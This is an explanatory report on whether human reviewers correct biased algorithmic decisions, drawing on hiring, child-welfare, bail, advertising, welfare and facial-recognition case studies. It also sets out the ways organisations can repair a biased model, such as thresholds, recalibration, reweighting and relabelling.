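In summer 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third of the participants had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, and that the fair AI minimised the influence of gender and nationality. The screen also showed a grade for each trait, so a participant with the generic AI could see that an applicant had lost marks for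 being a woman.

The professionals followed the two AIs equally often, and neither very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

The AI's advice still changed whom participants chose. Without AI, participants favoured women over otherwise similar men, and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women and Italians. A reviewer who ignores most recommendations can therefore still pass on a system's bias, even after being warned about it. Participants who had said they preferred one sex or nationality also chose such candidates more often, to the same extent with either AI or without one.

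Two features of the experiment made correction unlikely. Participants saw only the facts that the AI had used, so they had no other information to check its recommendations against. They also earned more when their chosen applicant performed well, but were not paid for being fair. The generic AI discriminated but predicted well, and most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI.

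Real employers may create the same incentive. Interviews with 13 of the participants found that professionals saw themselves as representing their company and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override an AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the work, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, though the experiment didn't test this.

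### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers may also follow a system selectively, accepting its advice when it matches a stereotype and questioning it otherwise. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, call this selective adherence. It would be worse than missing errors at random, because reviewers would approve the recommendations most likely to reflect prejudice.

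The experiment took place in the Netherlands, where ordinary citizens can sit on school boards. Participants imagined that they were on a board that had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 for future performance. Half of the participants read that an algorithm had produced the score, and half that human experts had. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate. The scores and evaluations always conflicted, because the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation.

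Across the first two studies, with 1,509 citizens, 11.1% of participants dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm and 10.5% when it came from experts. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the studies found no automation bias. The score seems to have had little influence from either source, since 9% of participants in the algorithm condition dismissed the third teacher, whom neither source rated worst.

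In the second study, the lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan surname for some participants and a typically Dutch one for the others. A third study repeated this with civil servants. The table shows how often participants of Dutch descent dismissed her.

| Who decided | Source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens | Human experts | 6.2% | 12.9% |
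| Civil servants | Algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants | Human experts | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across both human and algorithmic advice, citizens dismissed the teacher 12.3% of the time when she had a Moroccan surname and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc count this as evidence of selective adherence, based on a one-sided test they had registered in advance (p = 0.042). The difference is not significant on the more usual two-sided test (p = 0.083). Nearly all of it came from participants who received advice from human experts. Among those advised by the algorithm, 22 of 189 people dismissed the teacher with the Moroccan surname and 23 of 216 dismissed the one with the Dutch surname, which is not evidence of selective adherence.

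The pattern reversed among the 1,345 civil servants, who were less likely to follow advice from the algorithm than from the experts (4.8% against 8.6%), and less likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher if she had a Moroccan surname. This is likely because the survey went out in February 2021, a month after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm to flag applications for benefits as high-risk, with nationality among its criteria. Employees checked the flagged applications by hand, and the authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, many of them with dual nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory.

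A third of the civil servants named the scandal when asked for an example of an algorithm in government. It seems plausible that the scandal had made them more wary, but nobody had surveyed them before it broke, so they may simply differ from the citizens in the earlier studies. If the scandal was the cause, the effect may fade. The scandal is stronger evidence about human review than the surveys, because real officials with access to the full files failed to stop a discriminatory system for years.

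### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has provided the best natural test of whether reviewers notice errors. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a hotline worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, a tool has given workers a score from 1 to 20 that summarises hundreds of administrative records. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scores 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to override that label.

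Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the facts, so workers had seen some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their analysis covers 11,802 reports from before and after the launch and excludes cases in which workers had no choice.

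Workers investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory. When the label was a mistake, they investigated 57%. In the terms of signal detection, they had a hit rate of 43% for false labels, and they must have overridden fewer than 34% of the correct ones. That isn't a large difference. (An override of a correct label isn't necessarily an error, because the score predicts long-term risk and doesn't take the current allegation into account.)

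Workers did better when the tool made a family look safer than it was. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose real score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Cases that should have had the mandatory label were investigated about equally often whatever score appeared on the screen, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Investigators' findings support these choices. After visiting families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was understated and for 15% of the others.

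The workers could do this because they heard the call and could look up a family's history in the county's own system, where the records were correct. They had also done the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later, who have never worked without a score, would do as well.

Workers compensated for the fault, apparently without recognising it. The tool didn't display the facts behind a score. The researchers think workers might have spotted the false zeros if it had, but might instead have trusted the displayed facts and stopped checking the records. A county that relied only on its reviewers could therefore have made good decisions for a long time while its data feed was broken. The validity checks described earlier would test for the zeros directly.

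### Did the workers reduce the racial gap?

In 2022, a second group of researchers used the Allegheny data to publish an analysis of what would have happened if the tool had made the decisions. The county then told them that its own analysis used different data and exclusions, and sent them a new file. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the calculations with the new file, which reduced the sample from 51,750 children to 35,697.

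| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The researchers conclude that workers reduced the disparity that the tool would have produced alone. The reduction is large, from 17.9 to 7.1 points, and the first analysis gave a similar result (from 20 to 9 points). But the workers' own disparity was already 7.8 points before they saw any scores, so it hardly changed. It may be more accurate to say that they kept the tool from increasing the disparity.

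The size of the tool's gap also depends on the assumption that the county would investigate every child the tool rated high-risk. That is 58% of all children, more than the workers investigated. If the county had investigated only the children with a mandatory label, the rates would have been 32.5% for Black children and 20.8% for white children. That gap is smaller in percentage points, at 11.7, but larger in relative terms.

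Neither analysis can show which decisions were better for the children. The tool alone predicted its own target outcomes more accurately than the workers did in the first analysis (51.0% against 46.5%), but slightly less accurately in the second (48.4% against 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about this. They note that an investigation can itself affect what happens to a child, and that workers weren't trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

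### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies compare actual outcomes with hypothetical ones, but Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran an experiment. It took place in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate, and they could see a risk score from 1 to 20 for only a random half of households. The trial covered 4,681 children, and workers looked at the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

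Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to build an index of harm from six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, such as visits for injuries and avoidable emergencies. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had the score (p = 0.046). These children also had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, but this result was less certain (p = 0.068). The researchers had specified the six measures in advance but not the index, so a p-value this close to 0.05 is moderate evidence at best.

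The teams seem to have improved by choosing better among the reports. They weren't obeying the score, since high-scoring children were no more likely to get a visit, and the teams investigated the same share of children as before. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, up from 6%. The meeting notes also contained more mentions of siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more time for the current allegation.

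The results on race are large but uncertain. Teams that did not see the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average risk score than another child with a similar score, while teams that saw it investigated both at about the same rate. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23, which gives a percentage a margin of error of about 20 points. The score also appeared to halve differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but none of these reductions was statistically significant. An earlier draft reported a highly significant joint result, but the researchers traced it to an error in how a statistical program handled their data.

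This trial tested the effect of giving human decision-makers a tool, which may have reduced their own bias. That is slightly different from testing whether people correct an algorithm, which is the most important question for a biased system. To find out, a study would need some cases that the algorithm decided alone, which Grimon and Mills say was legally and practically impossible. They instead estimated statistically how the score alone would have performed, and conclude that workers with the score probably did better, including for Hispanic and low-income families.

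### What override rates reveal

An organisation can easily count how often its reviewers override recommendations, but the override rate alone is hard to interpret. If reviewers override 1% of recommendations, the model may be excellent or the reviewers may not be reading the files. If they override many, they may be correcting errors or acting on their own prejudices.

It is more useful to split overrides by group and direction. Suppose the loan officers never reverse an approval but do reverse some refusals.

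| | Model's selection rate | Refusals that officers reversed | Final selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 400 of 4,000 (10%) | 55% |
| Group B | 42% | 46 of 1,160 (4%) | 44.3% |

The officers have overridden about 9% of all refusals. Each override helped an applicant, but together they widened the gap from 8 to 10.7 points. A monitor that checked only the model's recommendations would miss this increase.

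Something similar has happened in Kentucky, where judges deciding bail receive a risk score for each defendant. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise a study by Albright, who found that the racial gap in detention grew after judges began receiving the scores. It grew because judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and because judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe research by Stevenson, who found that Kentucky judges released more defendants just after the scores became compulsory, but that this effect had almost vanished within a few years.

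In Allegheny County, by contrast, race made little difference to how workers treated the tool's labels. After the launch, investigations rose for both Black and white children who should have had a mandatory label, though slightly more for white children. Investigations did not vary with the poverty rate of the family's neighbourhood.

Whether people correct a mistaken recommendation can also depend on the direction of the error. De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention a study of Maryland courts in which human errors had produced wrong sentencing recommendations. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient and discount those that were mistakenly harsh.

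Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations review overrides to detect bias. The lender would need to record a reason for each override to do this. If officers reversed refusals in group A because those applicants sent in missing payslips, the lender could start asking everyone for them. If the recorded reason was usually "good impression", the officers would be the more likely source of bias.

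### Why the results differ

The favourable and unfavourable studies differ most obviously in what the reviewers knew. Hotline workers had heard the call and could read the correct records. The Colorado tool did not use the current allegation, and workers knew this, so they understood what they could add. The professionals in the Commission's experiment had six facts about each applicant, all of which the AI had already used. Even a conscientious loan officer is in the same position if she sees only the model's inputs.

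The kind of task may also matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most evidence of automation bias comes from tasks such as flying a plane or reading a scan, which have a right answer that a person could in principle find. Studies of algorithm aversion have mostly concerned predictions of what people will do, where everyone makes mistakes and a reviewer can always believe that she knows better. Lending and hiring involve such predictions, which fits the low rates of agreement in the Dutch and Commission experiments. But there is a right answer to whether a data field is blank, so the same loan officer might trust the system too much when checking data and too little when judging whether an applicant will repay.

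Workload is a simpler explanation. The lender refuses 5,160 applications a month, and checking each one for ten minutes would take 860 hours, the full-time work of more than five people. Earlier research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that people rely more on a machine when they are short of time or the task is complex, and less when they have to answer for the decision. Short experiments can't test the effect of workload well, because participants who choose one teacher to dismiss, or work through 12 pairs of applicants, don't experience the boredom of a job in which the system is nearly always right.

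Rules and rewards also influence whether reviewers correct a recommendation. In Allegheny County, a worker needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label but not to accept one, which made it easier to investigate unnecessarily than to wrongly skip an investigation. If the lender requires approval only for overriding refusals, its officers will probably correct fewer wrongful refusals.

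These explanations fit the results, but none of the studies changed one factor at a time. De-Arteaga and colleagues, for instance, based their explanations partly on conversations with the county's staff. The field studies also come from child protection, where workers can investigate only a limited number of families and a wrong decision can be fatal. Loan officers and recruiters have less at stake in each case and usually know less about the person.

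### Showing reviewers that the AI may be biased

One proposed remedy is to show reviewers a warning about the AI's bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 members of the public in the United States, half of them Black and half white. Participants decided whether to grant parole to people in invented profiles based on the COMPAS records. They made these decisions alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias, in varying orders. The recommendations and charts were simulated. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, and the charts showed high bias in half of the cases.

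The researchers calculated how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white parole candidates, regardless of which group had the higher accuracy. The average difference fell from 27 points without AI to 17 with the AI and 11 with the chart. The researchers conclude that fairness explanations significantly reduced bias.

A simpler explanation is that participants made a different number of decisions in each condition: 8 alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart. With 8 decisions, accuracy for each race depends on four cases, so one extra mistake changes it by 25 percentage points. Even an unbiased person would usually show an accuracy gap between races, and the gap would shrink as the number of decisions grew. The table compares the reported results with the average gap that chance alone would produce if participants were right 60% of the time for each race, which is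 roughly their actual accuracy.

| | Decisions | Reported gap by race | Reported gap by sex | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 27 points | 24 points | 27 points |
| AI | 16 | 17 points | 17 points | 19 points |
| AI and bias chart | 32 | 11 points | 11 points | 14 points |

In every condition, the reported gap is no larger than chance would produce. Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation beforehand and found the unequal numbers of decisions made no significant difference, but this calculation suggests they did. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that the charts made anyone fairer, or that the participants were biased to begin with. Repeating the experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would settle both questions.

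The paper also reports that participants denied parole more accurately with the chart. The share of denied candidates who had reoffended rose from 45% to 63%, while overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. But half of all the candidates had reoffended, so if people are right 60% of the time, that share should be above 50% even without the chart. The 45% figure therefore looks too low to be a fair baseline.

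Participants found the system significantly harder to use with the chart, and they identified the direction of the AI's bias correctly only 60% of the time. In the Commission's experiment, too, participants could see the marks the AI gave for gender, and they still discriminated against women. Knowing about a bias isn't enough for a reviewer to know what to do about it in a particular case.

### Other ways to organise the review

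Another approach is to stop giving reviewers a recommendation. In a hypothesis-driven design, the system presents evidence for and against the possible answers, and the reviewer chooses. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* reports that such designs kept people's evidence threshold close to what it was without AI. That would help if the recommendations are biased and the reviewers are fair, but it would also leave the reviewers' own biases in place.

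Group decisions are another option. The Colorado teams discussed each report until they agreed, and Grimon and Mills found that the tool improved equity more in larger teams. They hadn't assigned workers to teams at random, so the larger teams may have differed in other ways. Having five people make each decision would also be too expensive for a lender, except perhaps in disputed cases.

Most organisations will have to choose which cases to check. Faas and colleagues asked four groups of three people to oversee an AI that had graded university tests. Each person had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or to concentrate on borderline results. The researchers collected participants' experiences and ideas for better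 software, but didn't count how many errors each strategy caught.

For the lender, borderline cases would be refusals with a score just below the threshold, where a small correction could change the outcome. Checking only these would miss the worst data faults, because an applicant whose income appears as zero may score far below the threshold. The officers could instead check files with borderline scores, files with missing or unusual inputs, and a small random sample that might reveal unexpected problems.

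The lender can then test its reviewers by planting pairs of applications that contain the same error, such as a missing income, and differ only in details that suggest the applicant's group. If officers catch the error equally often in both versions, and equally rarely reverse planted refusals that are correct, they are applying the same criterion to both groups. To detect a difference between catching 80% of errors for one group and 50% for the other, the lender would need about 40 planted errors per group, which it could spread over several officers and months. It would have to remove the planted cases before calculating its real selection rates.

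## Correcting a system after bias is found

Suppose the lender retrains its system and its chart raises an alarm soon afterward. Group B's selection rate has fallen from 42% to 39%, while group A's is still 50%. If the change is real, the lender is refusing about 60 more people in group B every month than it did at launch, so it should limit the harm without waiting to find the cause.

### From the alarm to the repair

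An analyst first recalculates the gap from the decision log, in case the monitor has counted some applications twice or missed a branch. She also checks whether the lender has started using the model on different people. Such a change affected a model that predicts suicidal behaviour at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. In February 2021, the number of patients staff would have to screen to find one true case jumped from about 19 to 136. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, traced the jump to a decision to use the model on a much broader population. Among the original kind of patient, the number was 22, so the model's performance on them had hardly changed.

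If the gap is real, the lender can pause the model, return to the earlier version or send some decisions to people. Pausing the model would leave loan officers to review all 10,000 applications, which at ten minutes each would occupy more than ten people full-time. Returning to the earlier version is quicker, but it helps only if the new version introduced the fault. A broken income feed would cause errors in the old version too. Having officers check refused files with missing or unusual inputs takes less staff time than a full review, but it would not correct a bias the model learned from complete records.

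Engineers then look for the cause and build a repair. Before releasing it, the lender should run the repaired model alongside the old one on the same live applications, without using the repaired model's outputs to make decisions. Any difference in results must then come from the models. Comparing separate months instead would require two or three months of data from before the repair and as many from after it to confirm a change of 3 points.

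Each step needs someone with the authority to carry it out.

| Step | Who | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the alarm | Analyst | Read the decision log and the group data |
| Limit the harm | Manager on duty | Pause the model or restore the old version the same day |
| Find the cause | Engineer | Get records from suppliers and other departments |
| Repair | The model's owner, with a lawyer | Change the threshold, the label or the training data |
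| Test | Someone who didn't build the repair | Block the release |
| Watch again | Analyst | Reopen the case if the gap returns |
| Put past decisions right | Senior manager | Reopen files and pay compensation |

An organisation that rents its model may be unable to repair it. Davis, Walsh and Matheny point out that licences can forbid a hospital to recalibrate or retrain a commercial model. They also say that current guidance leaves open whether and when a hospital should pause a tool because it is unfair. The lender should therefore write its own rule in advance, such as pausing the model if a confirmed impact ratio falls below 0.75. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, advise hospitals to set up a committee with mixed expertise. A committee seems right for choosing a repair, but it probably meets too seldom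 to stop a faulty model in time.

### Moving thresholds and recalibrating scores

The fastest repair is to change the approval threshold. Suppose a lender earns $2,000 on each repaid loan and loses $3,000 on each default, so it breaks even on applicants with a 60% chance of repaying. The first month's approvals would then earn it about $7.3 million. To equalise selection rates, the lender would approve 160 more people in group B, all low scorers, of whom 112 would default. That would cost it $240,000, or about 3% of the profit. To equalise true-positive rates, it would approve 240 more people instead of 160, at a cost of about 5% of the profit. Of those 240 people, 168 would default and have damaged credit.

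Both changes give group B a lower threshold than group A, which is probably unlawful in the United States. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from treating applicants differently because of race or sex, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly prohibits employment tests from having different cutoff scores by race or sex. Lowering the threshold for everyone avoids this problem. But this model gives only two scores, so the lender would have to approve all 10,000 applicants and would lose more than the month's profit.

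Recalibration changes the scores instead of the cutoff, so that a score of 0.60 again means a 60% chance of repaying. In the first month it would change nothing, because the scores are already accurate in both groups. Suppose a year of trial loans to refused applicants showed that low scorers in group B repay 45% of the time, not 30%. Recalibrating by group would raise their scores from 0.30 to 0.45, which is more accurate but still below 0.60, so none of them would get a loan. Recalibration changes decisions only for people close to the cutoff.

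Recalibrating scores separately for each group requires the lender to know each applicant's group and adjust her score because of it, so it faces much the same legal objection as separate thresholds. A single recalibration for everyone avoids the objection, but in the veterans' surgery study such updates had mixed effects on the gaps between groups.

### Changing what the model learns

Reweighting leaves the records as they are but makes some of them count for more in training. Each case gets this weight:

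weight = (group's share of all cases × label's share of all cases) / share of cases with both

Suppose the lender uses the first month's decisions as labels. Group B submitted 20% of the applications, the lender approved 48.4% of all applications, and approved applications from group B make up 8.4% of all applications. Each approved application from group B gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.484 / 0.084, or about 1.15.

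| Training cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 4,000 | 0.97 | 3,872 |
| Group A, refused | 4,000 | 1.03 | 4,128 |
| Group B, approved | 840 | 1.15 | 968 |
| Group B, refused | 1,160 | 0.89 | 1,032 |

After reweighting, both groups have an approval rate of 48.4% in the training data. The new model's decisions may still be unequal, because applicants' incomes, debts and postcodes differ between the groups. If the lender trains on repayment instead, reweighting has no effect, because 90% of approved borrowers in each group repaid and every weight would therefore be 1.

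Reweighting usually makes the model somewhat less accurate, because the weighted data no longer matches the real records. Its legality is less clear than that of separate thresholds. The model doesn't need an applicant's group to score her, but the lender has still given records different weights because of group membership, and a court might object to that.

If the label is at fault, replacing it is a better repair. For example, if staff send group B's accounts to debt collectors sooner, the lender could count three missed payments, rather than referral to collectors, as a default. Group B's defaults might then fall from 84 to 63 while group A's stayed at 400. That would raise group B's repayment rate from 90% to 92.5%, and a retrained model would tend to give its members higher scores. The lender would have to relabel its old files and could no longer compare the new model's accuracy with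 the old one's. The change raises little legal doubt because the same definition applies to everyone, though the lender should be able to show that the new label still measures credit risk.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Two equally accurate models can reject different applicants. The lender could train 200 versions with different inputs and settings, discard any that are clearly less accurate than its current model, and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups. Lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative.

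The selected model's small gap will be partly due to chance. If all 200 models had a true gap of 8 points and their measurement errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would be less than 5 points. Models tested on the same applicants share much of their error, so chance would reduce the measured gap by less than this, but the lender should still measure the gap again on new applications. The search takes computing and staff time, and it may not find a better model.

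US law gives employers a reason to look for alternatives with less adverse impact, because an employer can lose a discrimination case if it refuses one that would serve its needs as well. But someone whom the old model would have recommended might argue that the employer chose the new model because of race.

### Meta's housing adverts

In June 2022 the US government alleged that Facebook's algorithms relied partly on protected traits, such as race and sex, to decide who saw housing adverts. According to the Justice Department's summary, Meta agreed in a settlement to stop using one targeting tool, build a system to even out delivery and pay a penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time.

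The Variance Reduction System compares the users an advert could have reached with those who saw it:

variance = ½ × Σ |group's eligible share − group's share of impressions|

An impression is one showing of an advert. The eligible share is the group's share of all the adverts shown to the target audience over the last 30 days. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but women get 60% of an advert's impressions, the variance is 10%. The system then changes the advertiser's bids in the auctions that decide which advert each user sees. It uses BISG to estimate race.

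The settlement led to numerical targets. Among housing adverts with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta had to keep the variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of adverts by sex and 81.0% by estimated race. An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked the results every four months and verified that Meta met the targets from May to August 2024. But Meta had proposed and paid the firm, with the Justice Department's consent, and supplied the totals it worked from. Guidehouse had no access to the system and ran no adverts of its own.

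Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran pairs of identical adverts for products such as golf and hair care. They declared only one of each pair as housing, which switched the system on. In all 18 pairs measured by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average delivery of adverts with the system on, and those adverts were likely to be close to their own average. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the system makes delivery consistent than that its target is right.

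Adverts with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people for the same budget, and each person cost 12% more to reach. In four of six tests of the hair-care advert, both groups compared saw it less. The settlement allows this, partly because its targets count impressions rather than people, so one woman who sees an advert 100 times balances 100 men who each see it once. The targets also give every advert equal weight. Using data on political adverts, Imana and colleagues estimate that exempting the largest 19% of adverts would exempt about 79% of impressions, though they don't show that Meta did this.

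A simpler method usually reached more people in every group. The researchers split a $20 budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and ran a separate campaign for each. The settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers this kind of targeting, but the researchers suggest that Meta could split the budget itself.

Meta also extended its system to job and credit adverts, for which the settlement set no targets. When the researchers declared the hair-care advert as a job or credit advert, 55% to 60% of the users who saw it were Black. The figure was 43% to 44% when they declared it as housing, and 60% to 65% without the system. These results, though from only one advert, suggest that the targets made a difference. The Justice Department expected court oversight of the housing system to last until 27 June 2026. After that, Meta's own commitment may be all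 that keeps the housing system as strict.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and left out gender and nationality. It wanted the share of people wrongly flagged to be the same in every group. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained these results for the first version.

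| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the city's measure, in the second row, but was harder on Dutch applicants by the measure in the last row. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

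The city reweighted the training data by nationality. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more. It did the opposite for cases that hadn't. In tests, the gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared. But the gap in the last row of the table grew, and so did a gap the city hadn't checked, between full-time parents and other applicants.

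In 2023 Amsterdam tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. It now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the model also flagged more people than the city intended and was no better than caseworkers at identifying the people who should be flagged. The official in charge stopped the pilot that November, after the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

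The city gives a more favourable account on openresearch.amsterdam. It describes the bias analysis as inconclusive and the model as apparently better than the old method, with fewer false positives. The two accounts of the model's performance contradict each other. Lighthouse Reports relied on totals that the city supplied, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own results.

It may be fair to call the gap between women and men "inconclusive". If half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 16.5% of the women and 13.5% of the men, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. If both rates were twice as high, chance would produce the resulting gap of six percentage points only about one time in a hundred.

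Another likely problem is that the city fitted its repair to an unusual population. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low for the pilot. That would explain the extra flags but not why the bias changed direction.

Applicants still faced a biased process after the city stopped using the model and returned to caseworkers. The city had also tested the caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The model had been biased against much the same groups, which was one reason the pilot ended.

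### The police threshold

UK police abandoned a correction that reduced bias in their facial recognition software because it made the software less useful. The software compares a picture of an unknown suspect, often from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photographs and returns the faces whose similarity is above a threshold. In September 2024 police chiefs learned that it was more likely to return the wrong person for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. They ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision a month later. According to internal documents quoted by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias, but forces complained about losing leads. The share of searches with a possible match had dropped from 56% to 14%.

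At about 25,000 searches a month, that would mean 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. Some of these matches would have been wrong, so the figure overstates what the police lost. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives laboratory false-positive rates of 5.5% for Black, 4.0% for Asian and 0.04% for white subjects. If real searches had similar rates, wrong matches would explain only a small part of the drop, and the police must have lost many correct matches too. But CCTV pictures may be harder to match than the test images, so the true proportion is uncertain.

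The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) emphasises that a trained user and an investigating officer check every possible match. These checks should reduce mistakes, but they won't necessarily reduce the disparity. If reviewers rejected 90% of the wrong matches in every group, the rates would fall to 0.55% for Black subjects and 0.004% for white ones, but the ratio would still be more than 100 to 1.

With better software, the police might not have faced this choice. They used version 5.5 of the program, although the supplier had reached version 5.9 and said its upgrades had significantly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm, which it says can run without significant differences between groups. It planned to start testing the new algorithm in police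 work in early 2026.

Few outsiders knew about the reversal at the time. Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, but the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, did not find out until late November 2025. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing because the ICO was in regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

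### The paused sepsis model

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patients arrived, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing a life-threatening response to infection. Nurses had found the number of alerts untenable, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

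*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the problem was widespread. From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, daily alerts across the hospitals rose from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The researchers didn't measure the alerts' accuracy, and the alerts may have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker. Either way, the hospital had a good reason to pause the model, because staff can't act on alerts they don't have time to read. Going back to an earlier version might not have helped, because the change was in the patients.

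The supplier, Epic, released a revised model in 2022 that hospitals could adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems, which kept calculating the old model's scores in the background. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged by the new model had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

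### What undoes a repair

Who bears the burden of a repair seems to matter as much as whether it works. Meta passed the cost on to advertisers, who couldn't see it on their bills, and a court settlement kept the system in place. The police bore the burden of the higher threshold themselves and could reverse it. The lender is in a similar position, because its own managers would notice a 3% fall in profit. They would find it harder to abandon the repair quietly if the lender published the gap and needed an outsider's agreement to change the limit.

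Amsterdam's repair failed in a different way, working on past cases but not on new applicants. A trial on live applications was therefore the right test, but it should have started without consequences for the people the system flagged. The city could then have corrected the threshold and kept testing.

A model can also distort the data used to train its successor. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation with intensive-care records in which prediction models worsened their own later performance and that of other models. For example, if a warning leads doctors to treat a patient and she recovers, the next model may learn that her symptoms were harmless.

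These four cases attracted attention from courts, journalists or researchers, so they can't show how often repairs fail elsewhere.

### Complaints and appeals

The Michigan nurses' complaints led to the pause before any study had counted the alerts. Davis, Walsh and Matheny note that users may spot a failing tool before a monitor detects a change in accuracy. Applicants can do the same if they have a way to object and someone looks for patterns in what they report.

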